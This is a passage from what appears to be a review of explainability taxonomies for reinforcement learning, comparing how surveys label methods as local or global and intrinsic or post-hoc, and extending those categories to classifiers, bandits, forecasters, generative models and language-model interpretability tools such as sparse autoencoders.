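| Decision tree | 10 | 17 |
| Graph | 5 | 9 |
| Equation | 4 | 2 |
| Program | 3 | 5 |
| Sum of the rows | 54 | 35 |
| Total given by Saulières | 54 | 34 |

The surrogate rows add up to 35, and so do the references listed in them, so the 34 is probably a slip.

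These totals seem to contradict Puiutta and Veith's finding that post-hoc methods are far more common than intrinsic ones, mostly because the two counts include different methods. The 54 and 35 cover only readable policies, so they leave out policy summaries, LIME, SHAP and most saliency maps, all of which explain agents after training. The 54 also include at least twelve works that weren't meant to be interpretable (eight of the hierarchies and four of the trees). One of those twelve estimates Q-values with an ensemble of trees, which hardly anyone could read. Saulières includes such works because of their form, much as Du and colleagues call any decision tree intrinsic regardless of its size.

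### Fourteen methods side by side

The table compares how the two surveys classify each shared method. Policy distillation, the fifteenth method on Puiutta and Veith's list, doesn't appear in Saulières's tables for the three targets.

| Method | Puiutta and Veith | Saulières | Likely cause of any difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fuzzy policies (if-then rules that a state can satisfy partly) | Global, intrinsic | Policy, inherently understandable | – |
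| Autonomous policy explanation (describes groups of states in words) | Global, post-hoc | Policy, surrogate MDP | – |
| Autonomous self-explanation (describes what an action should lead to) | Local, post-hoc | Action, expected outcome | – |
| Madumal and colleagues' causal models | Local, post-hoc | Action, expected outcome | – |
| PIRL | Global, intrinsic | Policy, surrogate program | Unclear definition |
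| Genetic programming (evolves policies in the form of equations) | Global, post-hoc | Policy, inherently understandable | Possibly two different papers |
| Reward decomposition | Global, post-hoc | Action, expected outcome | Different target |
| Hierarchical policies | Local, intrinsic | Policy, inherently understandable | Different target |
| Complementary RL | Local, post-hoc | Policy, surrogate graph | Different reading of the method |
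| Interestingness elements (picks out revealing moments of behaviour) | Local, post-hoc | Policy, summary | Different target |
| Expected consequences | Global and local, post-hoc | Sequence, comparison with an alternative | No sequence category in the older scheme |
| Soft decision trees and Linear Model U-Trees | Global and local, post-hoc | Policy, surrogate tree | Unclear definition |
| Analysis of deep Q-networks | Global, post-hoc | Policy, visual analysis, and action, saliency map | Two methods in one paper |

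To put a number on the agreement, count "policy" as global and "action" as local. Ten of the methods then have exactly one scope label in each survey, and the labels match for six of them. Some matches would happen by chance. Puiutta and Veith call five of the ten global, and Saulières's labels make seven of them global, so random labels in those proportions would match half the time ($0.5 \times 0.7 + 0.5 \times 0.3 = 0.5$). Cohen's kappa corrects for this. It is 0 for agreement at the level of chance and 1 for perfect agreement, and here it is

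$$\kappa = \frac{0.6 - 0.5}{1 - 0.5} = 0.2.$$

Ten methods are too few for a reliable estimate, but 0.2 is low for a distinction that so many surveys treat as basic.

Timing is harder to compare because Saulières separates readable-by-design methods from surrogates only for policies and MDPs, which leaves eight methods. The surveys agree on six and differ on PIRL and genetic programming. The difference on genetic programming may not be real, since Puiutta and Veith cite a 2018 paper and Saulières cites a 2019 paper with the same lead authors.

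### Why the labels differ

PIRL fits both of Puiutta and Veith's timing definitions because its program has a restricted form and also comes from a trained network. Saulières instead classifies methods by whether they learn one policy or two. PIRL learns two, so it is clearly a surrogate method, but that label no longer indicates which policy drives the car.

Even the one-or-two test has borderline cases. Saulières counts a method by Silva and colleagues as inherently understandable. The method trains a differentiable decision tree, whose smooth form allows training by gradients, and then converts it into an ordinary tree that people can read. The readable tree is arguably a second policy, although it has the same structure as the tree that learned the task.

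The surveys seem to classify reward decomposition by different targets of explanation. The reward bars shown to a user explain one action in one state. That is local by Puiutta and Veith's own definition, but they list the method as global without explaining why. They may do so because splitting a reward into named parts also clarifies the goals behind everything the agent does. Saulières lists a related 2024 paper by Saldiran and colleagues under policies, because it makes the reward function readable, and also under actions.

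Shu and colleagues' hierarchical policies control an agent that finds, collects and stacks coloured blocks in a version of Minecraft. Each skill is named with a short instruction. To carry out "stack blue", the agent calls simpler skills such as "find blue" and "get blue". An observer can see which skill is running, which is a local explanation, or read the whole hierarchy as a description of the policy. Under Saulières's rule, a readable policy counts as policy-level because the explanation of a single action follows from it. Puiutta and Veith have no such rule, and applying it would leave their cell for local, intrinsic methods empty.

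The disagreement over Lee's complementary RL probably comes from different readings of the paper. Saulières lists it among nine works that represent a policy as a graph. In most of these, each node stands for a group of states, and the edges show how the agent's actions lead from one group to another. A graph of the whole policy would be global under Puiutta and Veith's definition too, yet they list the method as local and don't describe it.

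The remaining differences have simpler explanations. Interestingness elements, like the video clips in Huber and colleagues' study, are individual moments that give an impression of the whole agent. They are local if a survey labels the moments and global if it labels their purpose. Zahavy and colleagues studied deep Q-networks both by mapping a network's internal representations and by making saliency maps for particular states. One label can't describe both, but a survey could avoid this problem by labeling each explanation separately.

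### When the environment is readable

Saulières applies the timing labels to the problem the agent has to solve (the MDP) as well as to the policy. A method that uses a readable MDP from the start is intrinsic, and one that turns an unreadable MDP into a readable one is post-hoc. In its policy category, the survey lists 33 intrinsic works and 16 post-hoc ones.

Bewley and Lécué, for example, learned a reward function as a decision tree for a simulated four-wheeled robot that has to reach a certain area without hitting obstacles. The tree tests features such as the robot's position, and each leaf gives a reward. Their method is intrinsic in the extended sense. Bekkemoen and Langseth apply a post-hoc method to Mountain Car. It clusters the states, shows a typical state and action for each cluster, and draws a graph of how the car moves between clusters.

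The extension makes it much easier for an explanation to qualify as "intrinsic". Mountain Car's whole MDP fits in a few lines, so it is readable by design. The extended label, taken literally, would apply to an explanation of any agent trained on it, including a neural network that nobody can read. A readable reward usefully shows what the training encouraged, but not how the trained network chooses its actions. The label should specify what is intrinsic, as in "intrinsic reward function" or "intrinsic policy".

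"Post-hoc" also refers less clearly to what happens after training. All 16 post-hoc works change how the state is represented, but not all of them do so after training. François-Lavet and colleagues add a term to the training objective so that the agent learns a more readable representation of the state as it learns the task. By the usual definition, that method would be closer to intrinsic.

### Surveys of classifiers and language models

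Surveys outside RL also sort methods inconsistently. In *Shortcomings of Interpretability Taxonomies for Deep Neural Networks*, Søgaard (2022) examined ten classification schemes and judged every one redundant, incomplete or inconsistent. Six methods appeared in more than one scheme, and four of them had conflicting labels. For instance, most authors call LIME local, but one group calls it both local and global.

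Many of the faults come from mixing different questions on one axis. One scheme lists "hidden semantics" as an alternative to "rules" and "examples", but hidden semantics is a part of the model to be explained, while rules and examples are forms of explanation. Another scheme adds a "pre-model" category for analysing data before training. Søgaard objects that such an analysis can't be local or global, since it doesn't refer to a model. Saulières's readable MDPs are open to a similar objection, because someone can write a reward function before any policy exists.

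Søgaard has two complaints about using timing to separate intrinsic from post-hoc methods. First, the boundary is arbitrary. Researchers usually fit a probe to a network's internal activity after training the network, but if they fitted it during the last round of training, it would be unclear whether the probe was intrinsic or post-hoc. Second, "post-hoc" means "after the prediction" for local methods and "after training" for global ones.

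The second complaint is weaker for an ordinary classifier, because a saliency map for a finished model comes after both training and the decision it explains. In RL, an explanation can more easily fit one meaning without the other, since an agent acts throughout its training. For example, a saliency map for an action in the agent's tenth practice run comes after the decision but well before the end of training.

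In place of the usual definition of scope, Søgaard proposes one based on how a method works. A method is global if it includes an inductive function, meaning a step that fits new parameters $v$ to a model $w$ and a sample of inputs $X$. For a linear approximation of the model, that step would be

$$\hat v = \arg\min_{v} \sum_{x \in X} \ell\big(v(x),\, w(x)\big).$$

Søgaard calls a method global if it has to be fitted to a sample, and local otherwise. A probe is therefore global. Gradients are local, even when averaged over a whole dataset, because computing each one takes only a single input. Søgaard also replaces timing with a distinction between methods that use only forward passes, which run from the input to the output, and methods that also use backward passes, which send gradients or similar quantities back towards the input. Attention weights are local and forward, gradients are local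 and backward, and distillation is global and forward.

LIME is a problem for this definition. It fits a linear model to altered copies of an input, which looks like an inductive function, yet Søgaard counts it as local. This is apparently because LIME needs only one real input, whereas global methods typically need a representative sample, but the formal definition doesn't include that condition. The exception matters because Søgaard later argues that local methods can't be unfaithful, since they only read off quantities and don't imitate the model. LIME's linear model does imitate the classifier, and Slack and colleagues showed that it can mislead badly.

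Søgaard's definition would also create a new disagreement in RL. Puiutta and Veith, like Saulières, treat Madumal and colleagues' method as explaining one action, but this definition would make it global because of its fitted equations. Søgaard's version of scope concerns how a method produces an explanation, so it belongs with Saulières's "How?" and can't replace "What?".

Speith (2022) reviewed eleven papers in *A Review of Taxonomies of Explainable Artificial Intelligence (XAI) Methods* and found similar conflicts. Some are only differences in wording. For example, two of the three labels given to LIME, "explanation by simplification" and "surrogate model", mean the same thing. Other conflicts arise because authors classify different aspects of a method. One survey classifies counterfactual explanations as local and another classifies them as example-based, and both can be right.

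Two surveys disagree more fundamentally about DeepLIFT and Integrated Gradients, which both score how much each input feature contributed to a neural network's output. One classes DeepLIFT as based on perturbations (small changes to the input) and Integrated Gradients as based on gradients. The other classes Integrated Gradients as based on perturbations and DeepLIFT as a method that exploits the network's structure. Both methods compare the input with a reference input using the network's internals, so either label is arguable.

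Speith proposes combining the schemes, with separate entries for timing, scope, how a method works, the kind of result and the output format, and allowing several answers within an entry. That would accommodate Puiutta and Veith's double entries, but it wouldn't settle how to classify PIRL, which depends on what "intrinsic" means. Adding entries also makes a scheme harder to grasp, and Speith notes that one existing list has more than 30, too many to give a newcomer an overview.

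### Measuring agreement

No published study appears to have measured how often people agree when they label the same XAI methods as local or global, or as intrinsic or post-hoc. Comparing existing surveys is not a good way to measure this, because they use different definitions and sometimes label different versions of a paper.

*From Anecdotal Evidence to Quantitative Evaluation Methods* (Nauta, Trienes and colleagues, 2022) categorises 312 papers that introduced an XAI method and finds that most of the methods explain single predictions.

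*Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise* (2026) comes closest to testing labelling. Seven language models from six companies classified 186 claims from interpretability papers, using the same written instructions and examples. For each claim, they judged the level of causal evidence the method could provide and the level the claim required. The researchers decided in advance to count a Krippendorff's alpha above 0.6 as substantial agreement (like kappa, alpha is 0 for chance agreement and 1 for perfect agreement). The same design would work for scope and timing labels, but human annotators would make a better test, because language models learn from much the same text and may make the same mistakes.

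## Applying categories built for reinforcement learning to other machine learning

Several XRL surveys replace or extend the categories of scope and timing with ones taken from RL, such as the reward or the agent's long-term behaviour. These categories fit some kinds of models outside RL well but hardly apply to others.

### The objection to borrowed labels

In *A Survey on Explainable Reinforcement Learning*, Qing, Liu and colleagues (2022) argue that classifying interpretability methods by scope and timing is inappropriate for RL, because the scheme was made for models that predict from data and ignores important parts of RL such as the reward and the policy. They name Puiutta and Veith among those who adopted it.

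That conclusion goes too far, since an explanation of one push in Mountain Car is local even if it also mentions other things. But the labels leave out a lot. A saliency map of a Pac-Man screen, a chart of the rewards an agent expects, and a causal chain from supply depots to destroyed buildings can all count as "local, post-hoc", although they answer quite different questions.

Four surveys offer alternatives. *A Survey of Explainable Reinforcement Learning* (Milani, Topin and colleagues, 2022), which has the same title as Saulières's survey, uses three categories. "Feature importance" explanations cover the immediate context of a single action. "Learning process and MDP" explanations cover the training experiences, or the parts of the MDP, that led to the agent's behaviour. "Policy-level" explanations describe long-term behaviour, for example by summarising typical runs.

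Qing and colleagues sort methods by whether they explain the agent model, the reward, the state or the task. State explanations may concern past, current or predicted future states. Task explanations show how a high-level controller divides a task among low-level controllers.

*A Survey on Interpretable Reinforcement Learning*, by Glanois and colleagues, divides an RL system into its inputs, its models of transitions and preferences (usually a reward function), and its decision-making. Few realistic systems are simple enough for a person to work through as a whole, so Glanois and colleagues apply Lipton's definitions to each component separately. A system's reward and policy can then be readable even if its inputs are not.

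*Explainability in reinforcement learning* (Krajna, Brcic and colleagues, 2022) keeps scope and timing and adds four more axes, the most important of which is the time horizon. Reactive explanations concern the immediate moment, and proactive ones longer-term consequences. If a car stops, the reactive explanation is that a pedestrian appeared in front of it. The proactive explanation is that the car would otherwise have hit and injured the pedestrian.

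Qing and colleagues criticize Milani and colleagues' categories for overlapping. Milani and colleagues put programs like PIRL's under feature importance, but these programs also explain how an agent pursues a long-term goal, which is policy-level. Summaries made from transitions are policy-level, but they also identify training points, which belongs under the learning process. Milani and colleagues can answer the second example because they separate single influential transitions from whole trajectories that together describe long-term behaviour, but they have no similar answer for programs.

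Qing and colleagues say they avoid such ambiguity by assigning each method to one category according to its main objective. But they list Liu and colleagues' Linear Model U-Tree under both agent model and state, and they discuss a planning method by Lyu and colleagues under both reward and task. Krajna and colleagues classify reward decomposition as reactive, even though it shows expected future rewards and so fits their definition of proactive. Glanois and colleagues admit that their boundaries aren't completely sharp. Categories built for RL therefore don't prevent double labels, and methods that are hard to categorize in RL won't become easier to categorize when applied to other models, such as classifiers.

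### Classification as a one-step problem

One way to test these categories on a classifier is to write classification as a very short MDP. The state is an input $x$ and the action is the predicted label $\hat y$. The reward is 1 if $\hat y$ equals the true label $y$, which the agent can't see, and 0 otherwise. Then the episode stops. The return has only one term, so

$$Q^\pi(x, \hat y) = \mathbb{E}[R \mid x, \hat y] = P(y = \hat y \mid x).$$

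The policy $\pi$ does not appear on the right-hand side because, unlike in Mountain Car, the episode ends after one action. If 80% of applicants with a certain record repay, predicting "will repay" for one of them has a value of 0.8 and predicting "won't repay" has a value of 0.2, whatever the model predicts for anyone else. The best policy picks the most probable label, and a policy's average return is its accuracy.

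This merges explanation tasks that are separate in RL. A trajectory is just $(x, \hat y, r)$, so explaining a run is the same as explaining a prediction. The optimal Q-function gives the class probabilities, which many classifiers already estimate, so explaining an agent's Q-values is the same as explaining a classifier's scores.

| Scheme | Category | What it covers in one-step classification |
|---|---|---|
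| Milani and colleagues | Feature importance | Which parts of $x$ led to $\hat y$ |
| | Learning process and MDP | Influential training records and the training objective; no transitions |
| | Policy-level | The same as a global explanation |
| Qing and colleagues | Agent model | A readable classifier, or a separate mechanism that explains one |
| | Reward | A single right-or-wrong score |
| | State | The current input; no past or future states |
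| | Task | Empty, because there is no sequence of subtasks |
| Glanois and colleagues | Inputs | Whether people can understand the features |
| | Transition and preference models | The training objective; no transitions |
| | Decision-making | The classifier itself |
| Krajna and colleagues | Reactive | Every explanation of a prediction |
| | Proactive | Empty |

Glanois and colleagues' category of inputs is useful for classifiers and easy to overlook. If a bank trains a three-question decision tree on numbers that a neural network extracted from applicants' bank statements, anyone can follow the tree, but the questions may be meaningless. Calling the tree intrinsically interpretable would hide this problem, while saying that it makes decisions in a readable way from unreadable inputs would be accurate.

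Part of the transition category also applies outside reinforcement learning. Milani and colleagues include in this category work by Rupprecht and colleagues, who learned a generative model of an environment and used it to find states in which an agent's predicted return is low. The same search works on a classifier, because it needs a model of possible inputs but not of transitions between them.

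Policy summaries survive the reduction but can change their meaning. Amir and Amir, whose method Milani and colleagues describe, choose which moments of an agent's behaviour to show partly by their importance:

$$I(s) = \max_a Q^\pi(s,a) - \min_a Q^\pi(s,a).$$

For an agent, this picks out moments when a bad choice would greatly reduce the agent's reward. For the bank, if the probability of repayment is $p$, the formula becomes $|p - (1-p)|$. That is 0.98 for an applicant who is 99% likely to repay and 0 for one who is 50% likely to. The summary would show the most clear-cut applicants and leave out the borderline ones, which an auditor would probably want to see first.

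### What people infer from feature importance

Milani and colleagues translate the feature importance category into supervised learning terms themselves, equating the state with the input and the action with the label. Many of the techniques in this category came from supervised learning, so they unsurprisingly work on classifiers. The conclusions people draw from the results carry over less easily.

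In *Exploratory Not Explanatory*, Atrey, Clary and Jensen (2019) studied how researchers use saliency maps to explain agents that play Atari games. They found 46 claims based on these maps in 11 papers. In all 46, the researchers took the highlighted areas to be what the agent was focusing on, and in 40 they also explained the agent's behaviour. Only three of the claims came with further experimental evidence.

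Atrey and colleagues then tested three hypotheses of this kind by changing the state of the game. In Breakout, the player bounces a ball against a wall of bricks, and a popular explanation of agents' behaviour is that they learn to aim at a gap in the wall. A saliency map highlights the gap, but when the researchers shifted the bricks sideways, the highlighting got weaker in one direction and stronger in the other. Moving the ball and paddle as well didn't restore the original pattern. The highlighting depended heavily on where the gap was, so it wasn't good evidence that the agent aims at gaps.

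In Amidar, a game similar to Pac-Man, the saliency map often highlights the displayed score. Researchers changed the displayed score in four ways, for example by resetting it to zero every few steps. This changed how much reward the agent collected, usually because it died early, but the highlighting stayed much the same, so nearly identical maps can accompany good and bad play. The correlation between the change in reward and the change in saliency was only 0.04 to 0.27.

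The third hypothesis was that the agent in Amidar notices enemies when they are close. Moving the enemies nearer or further away had almost no effect on how strongly the map highlighted them. In ordinary play, the correlations between distance and saliency were weak and differed in sign. (For one enemy the correlation was −0.275 and highly significant, so the paper's statement that there is no correlation is slightly too strong.)

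Atrey and colleagues conclude that saliency maps are useful for forming hypotheses about an agent but can't confirm them. They note that an image classifier only has to assign a label to a picture, while researchers use an agent's saliency maps to make claims about behaviour over many frames. Saying that a network relied on a dog's ears stays fairly close to what a saliency map shows, but saying that an agent aims at a gap also means attributing a goal to the agent and assuming a series of actions towards it.

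Their test can also be used on classifiers, for example by moving a dog to the other side of a photograph and checking whether the highlighting follows it. But a game simulator can redraw the whole screen correctly after a change, while an edited photograph may contain artifacts that affect the classifier.

Another experiment, on the platform game CoinRun, shows how to support a claim about feature importance. The only reward in CoinRun is a fixed bonus for collecting a coin at the end of a level, so the value estimate of a network playing the game is roughly its estimated probability of finishing. Explaining that estimate is much like explaining a classifier that sorts screens into "will finish" and "won't finish".

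Researchers traced the estimate back to a hidden layer of the network and found features there that respond to coins, enemies and buzzsaws. They then edited the network's weights to remove the buzzsaw feature. The share of levels lost to buzzsaws rose from 0.37% to 12.76%, while losses to enemies hardly changed. When they made the buzzsaws invisible to the original network, it lost 32.20% of levels to them, so the network must have had other ways of detecting buzzsaws. The same kind of edit could test a feature in a classifier.

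One popular tool for interpreting image classifiers failed on the CoinRun network. The tool starts with an image of random noise and adjusts it until a chosen neuron responds strongly. This works well for networks trained on photographs, but here it produced only clouds of colour beyond the first layer. The researchers suspect this happened because the game takes little visual skill, so the network can rely on small patterns of pixels.

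The variety of the training data also made a difference. Two raters found an average of about 20% of features interpretable in networks trained on only 100 levels, compared with about 84% in networks trained on 100,000. The ratings were subjective, and the researchers call their explanation highly unproven. But if variety is the cause, a classifier trained on very uniform pictures should be just as hard to interpret, and the difficulty has little to do with RL.

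### Tracing behaviour back to training data

Milani and colleagues' learning-process category includes a method by Gottesman and colleagues that identifies influential training points. These are recorded transitions whose removal would cause a large change in the estimated Q-values. For a classifier, the influence of record $i$ on the score for input $x$ is

$$I_i(x) = f_D(x) - f_{D \setminus i}(x),$$

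where $f_D$ is the model trained on all the data and $f_{D \setminus i}$ is the model trained without that record.

Suppose one leaf of the bank's tree contains five past applicants, four of whom repaid, so anyone who reaches that leaf gets a score of 0.8. Removing one of the four would lower the score to 0.75, while removing the person who defaulted would raise it to 1. If the tree otherwise stays the same, the defaulter's record has four times the influence of any other record in the leaf.

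The influence of a record can spread further in RL. A deep Q-network learns to match targets of the form

$$r + \gamma \max_{a'} Q(s', a'),$$

so its estimate for one state depends on its estimate for the next. Removing the record of the car reaching the flag could change the estimates for positions dozens of steps earlier. In the bank's tree, removing a record only affects applicants who reach the same leaf, provided that the tree keeps its shape.

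An agent's experiences also affect what it experiences later. If the car had never reached the flag in that run, it would have learned something different, driven differently and recorded different transitions. Removing one transition from a finished log doesn't capture this effect. The effect doesn't arise with the bank's records because they are fixed.

According to Milani and colleagues, it is unclear how to use influential experiences to remove unwanted behaviour. Classifiers have the same problem. Deleting the defaulter's record would raise the score for similar applicants to 1, making it less accurate.

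### Splitting a reward and splitting a score

Reward decomposition divides the reward into several types, such as deliveries and collisions, and estimates the future return from each. The action-value function is then a sum:

$$Q^\pi(s,a) = \sum_c Q^\pi_c(s,a).$$

Suppose a delivery robot can either cut across a car park or stay on the pavement.

| Type of reward | Car park | Pavement | Advantage of the pavement |
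|---|---|---|---|
| Deliveries | 20 | 17 | −3 |
| Collisions | −8 | −2 | +6 |
| Battery use | −3 | −4 | −1 |
| Fines | −1 | 0 | +1 |
| Total | 8 | 11 | +3 |

The robot stays on the pavement. Qing and colleagues describe two ways of explaining such a choice, both from Juozapaitis and colleagues. A reward difference explanation lists every value in the last column. A minimal sufficient explanation gives the fewest advantages that together outweigh all the disadvantages. The pavement's disadvantages add up to 4 and its advantage in collisions is 6, so "fewer collisions" is enough to explain the choice.

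An additive classifier also produces a sum, $f(x) = \sum_j f_j(x_j)$, with one term for each feature. For a refused loan applicant it might be

$$f(x) = \underbrace{1.1}_{\text{income}} \underbrace{{}-0.9}_{\text{debt ratio}} \underbrace{{}-0.5}_{\text{late payments}} = -0.3,$$

where the bank lends if the total is above zero. On a bar chart, the two explanations would look almost the same, but their terms mean different things.

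Each term in the bank's sum depends on one feature, whereas each term in the robot's sum may depend on every feature of the state. The risk of a collision, for example, depends on the traffic, the weather and the robot's speed. The decomposition therefore shows what the robot could gain or lose, but not which features of the state led to the estimate. If a neural network estimates the collision term, that estimate needs a separate explanation.

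The robot's terms also depend on what it does later, whereas the bank's −0.9 for the debt ratio doesn't depend on any later decision. If a software update made the robot drive more slowly in car parks, the true collision term for the car park might improve from −8 to −4, although the current state would be the same. All of the robot's terms therefore have to assume the same future policy. Otherwise one term might assume the fastest driving and another the safest, and the total would be a return that no single policy can achieve.

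People can check each of the robot's terms separately, which is an advantage over the bank's score. For example, they can run the robot many times and compare its actual collisions with the prediction. The bank can check its total score against repayments, but it has no later event to check whether −0.9 was the correct contribution for the debt ratio.

Reward decomposition is also hard to place on the timing axis. Krajna and colleagues label it local and post-hoc, but Milani and colleagues explain that the designer divides the reward before the agent starts learning. That makes the method partly intrinsic, like a network with a layer of named concepts. Krajna and colleagues also note that the method works only if the reward has natural parts.

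In one-step classification, a right-or-wrong reward has only one part, so there is nothing to decompose. But a lending decision can have several. Suppose a loan earns the bank \$100 in interest if the borrower repays and loses \$1,000 if not, and an applicant has an 88% chance of repaying. Lending then has an expected value of

$$0.88 \times 100 - 0.12 \times 1000 = 88 - 120 = -32$$

dollars. The bank should refuse, even though the applicant will probably repay. The two parts of the sum explain why, and they don't require any future steps.

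The closest counterpart to a reward in ordinary supervised learning is the loss, which compares a model's output with the label. A Q-network estimates future rewards every time it chooses an action, but a trained classifier can't calculate its loss when it scores a loan applicant, because nobody knows yet whether that person will repay. An explanation in terms of the loss is therefore about why training produced this model. For example, the loss for a concept bottleneck model has a separate term for each concept, but the trained model doesn't use those terms to make predictions.

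### Between classifiers and agents

Many systems are neither ordinary classifiers nor full RL agents. The RL categories that apply to them depend on the feedback they learn from and whether their outputs affect their later inputs.

| System | Feedback | Effect of outputs on later inputs |
|---|---|---|
| Contextual bandit | Reward for the chosen action only | None, by assumption |
| Recommender system | Clicks, viewing time or return visits | Usually real, but many models ignore it |
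| Time-series forecaster | The value that later occurs | Often none on the world, but forecasts may become inputs |
| Clustering | A measure of fit, with no correct labels | None |
| Step-by-step image generator | Example images, and sometimes a reward | Each step works on the previous step's output |

A contextual bandit chooses an action for each input and learns only the reward for that action. Its choice does not affect the next input. Lending is closer to this than to classification, because a bank finds out whether people repay only if it lends to them. Reward explanations therefore apply to contextual bandits, but transition and task explanations do not.

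Tracing decisions to training data matters more for a bandit, because earlier decisions determined which data exist. If an old model refused loans to nearly all self-employed people, the bank has few records of how they repay. Milani and colleagues mention that Gottesman and colleagues' method can help users find what kind of data is missing. A lender could use it this way, because a single record with a very large influence suggests that there are too few like it.

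Whether a proactive explanation is correct for a recommender system depends on how its developers trained it. Suppose a person has a 30% chance of clicking on a celebrity video and a 25% chance of clicking on a documentary. A system trained to predict clicks recommends the video. Suppose another system adds an estimate of the value of future visits, so that the video scores $0.30 + 0.50 = 0.80$ and the documentary scores $0.25 + 0.70 = 0.95$. This system recommends the documentary, and it is correct to explain that choice proactively, by saying that people who watch the documentary are more likely to come back.

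The same explanation would be wrong for the click predictor, because it doesn't calculate the effects of its recommendations, even if they do influence whether people come back. The credit model that Lipton's borrowers adapt to doesn't calculate its effects either. Studying these effects can explain what happens when people use the models, but not how the models reached their outputs.

Time-series forecasting suits Qing and colleagues' division of states into past, present and future better than ordinary classification does. They describe a method by Zhang and colleagues that calculates Shapley values for each feature at each time step. These values would also make sense for a model of electricity demand, where yesterday's temperature may matter more than today's. The state changes from one hour to the next, but the forecast usually doesn't cause the change. When it doesn't, $P(s' \mid s,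 a) = P(s' \mid s)$ in MDP notation, with the forecast as the action, so explanations based on an action's consequences have no use.

Some forecasting models use their own outputs as inputs. Suppose a model predicts each day's value as 0.8 times the previous day's. If today's measurement is too high by 10, the forecast for three days ahead is too high by $0.8^3 \times 10 = 5.12$. To explain that forecast, we have to follow the error through all three steps, much as we would follow an agent's trajectory. But the model has no reward and doesn't choose between actions.

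Clustering has no correct labels, so "reward 1 if $\hat y = y$" is undefined. Feature importance still works. In k-means, a common clustering method, each item belongs to the cluster with the nearest centre, and the squared distance is a sum over features. Take a customer with the values (2, 5) and two clusters with centres at (1, 1) and (5, 4):

$$(2-1)^2 + (5-1)^2 = 17, \qquad (2-5)^2 + (5-4)^2 = 10.$$

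The first feature favours the first cluster by 8 and the second feature favours the second cluster by 15, so the customer belongs to the second cluster because of the second feature. This is similar to comparing the robot's two routes, except that the terms stand for features instead of rewards. Training data matter too, because removing a customer can shift a centre and move other customers to a different cluster. The total distance that k-means minimises is the nearest thing to a reward, but it measures how well the clusters fit the data, not whether an assignment is correct.

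Generative models vary more. A model that produces an image in one pass is a one-step problem with a very large output, and anyone using a saliency map must first choose which part of the image to explain. A diffusion model starts with random noise and removes a little of it at each step. It therefore has intermediate states and something like a trajectory, so people can ask at which step a face appeared. The rule that leads from one state to the next is part of the generator, whereas in Mountain Car it is part of the environment.

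A diffusion model trained only to reproduce example images has no reward to explain. If its developers then train it further with a score for how much people like the finished picture, it has states, actions, transitions and a reward. All of the RL categories can then apply, including decomposing the score into parts such as realism and match to the request, even though the network's architecture may be unchanged.

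## Classifying explanations of language models

A language model writes text one token (a word, a piece of a word or a punctuation mark) at a time. Its developers first train it to predict the next token in a huge collection of text, which is supervised learning with labels taken from the text itself. They often continue with RL, in which the model writes whole answers and receives a reward for good ones. Companies also run language models as agents that search the web, edit files and run programs over many steps. The same network can therefore be described as both a classifier of next tokens and an RL policy, and the meaning of "local" depends on which description we use.

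### One answer or many choices

For a prompt $x$ and an answer with tokens $y_1, \dots, y_T$, the model gives a probability for each token based on everything before it. The probability of the whole answer is the product

$$P(y \mid x) = \prod_{t=1}^{T} \pi(y_t \mid x, y_1, \dots, y_{t-1}).$$

One can treat the answer as a single output, with $y$ as one long label for $x$, as in the one-step problem of the previous section. One can also treat it as a trajectory, where the state is the prompt plus the tokens so far, the action is the next token, and the transition rule adds that token to the text. If developers reward only the finished answer, for instance with 1 for a correct solution to a maths problem, every token choice in it has the same return when $\gamma = 1$.

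Both descriptions are correct, but they lead to different explanations. Suppose a bank asks a language model to assess a loan application and to give a reason before its verdict. There is a 30% chance that it starts with "The debt ratio is too high", and then it refuses 98% of the time. Otherwise it starts with "The income is sufficient" and refuses 5% of the time. The overall chance of a refusal is

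$$0.3 \times 0.98 + 0.7 \times 0.05 = 0.329.$$

If the model writes that the debt ratio is too high and then refuses, the token "refuse" is easy to explain, because the sentence before it made a refusal nearly certain. A saliency map for that token would probably highlight "too high", which the model wrote itself, and nothing in the applicant's record. But the applicant wants to know why the model refuses people like him about a third of the time, and that depends mostly on how the answer starts. An explanation of that refusal rate would be local and post-hoc, as is the explanation of the token.

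An agent also produces many answers in sequence. When a coding agent runs a test, the computer supplies the result, so the next state depends on an environment outside the model, as it does in Mountain Car. The agent may delete a file because of an error message from twenty commands earlier.

| Target | What stays fixed | Example |
|---|---|---|
| One token | The prompt and all earlier tokens | Why "refuse" follows "too high" |
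| One answer | The prompt | Why the model refused this applicant |
| One agent run | The task and the files and tools at the start | Why the agent deleted the file |
| The model | Nothing except the range of inputs | How the model treats debt in general |

### Sparse autoencoders

A single neuron in a language model often responds to several unrelated things, so a list of what each neuron responds to makes a poor explanation. According to the superposition hypothesis, this happens because a network represents more concepts than it has neurons, giving each concept its own pattern across many neurons. A sparse autoencoder is a small two-layer network that tries to recover those patterns. Researchers fit it to a trained model's activations, the numbers its neurons produce as it reads text. For a vector of activations $h$, a common version computes

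$$z = \mathrm{ReLU}(W_e h + b_e), \qquad \hat h = W_d z + b_d,$$

and its training minimises

$$\lVert h - \hat h \rVert^2 + \lambda \sum_i z_i,$$

where ReLU turns negative numbers into zeros. The vector $z$ is much longer than $h$, but the penalty $\lambda$ keeps most of its entries at zero for any one text. Each entry is called a feature. Researchers label a feature by looking at the texts that activate it, and might call one "Texas" because it responds to Texan cities and politicians.

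The autoencoder is easy to classify by timing. It is applied after training and doesn't choose any tokens, so it is post-hoc. *Mechanistic Interpretability for AI Safety* (Bereska and Gavves, 2024) also describes it as post-hoc, and contrasts it with training a model to avoid superposition.

Scope works much as it does for a decision tree. The full list of features is a global explanation, because each label should hold for every text, while the features active on one text are part of a local explanation. But the list depends on the texts used to fit the autoencoder. *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (Sharkey, Chughtai and colleagues, 2025) reports that autoencoders fitted to general pretraining text usually lack a good feature for refusing harmful requests, while those fitted to chat transcripts have one. A list from an autoencoder fitted to chat transcripts is therefore better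 classified as "global, over chat transcripts" than as "global".

A feature may also cover less than its label suggests. In *Circuit Tracing*, Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues (2025) used a relative of the sparse autoencoder, and many of its features seemed to mean "say this word". They wrote twelve prompts that Claude 3.5 Haiku, a small Anthropic model, completes with the word "during", and no feature was active on all twelve. In another known defect, a feature that seems to stand for US cities is inactive for New York and Los Angeles because more specific features represent those cities instead.

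To measure fidelity, researchers replace the model's activations $h$ with the reconstructions $\hat h$ and check how much worse the model predicts text. Sharkey and colleagues cite a test on GPT-4 with 16 million features, in which the model predicted text only as well as one trained with 10% of GPT-4's computing power. Predictions improve slowly with computing power, so this doesn't mean that the model lost 90% of its ability. In a test on the much smaller GPT-2, autoencoders with a wider scope had lower fidelity. Performance fell by 10% with autoencoders fitted to data for one task, and by 40% with autoencoders fitted to the full range of text.

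### Attribution graphs

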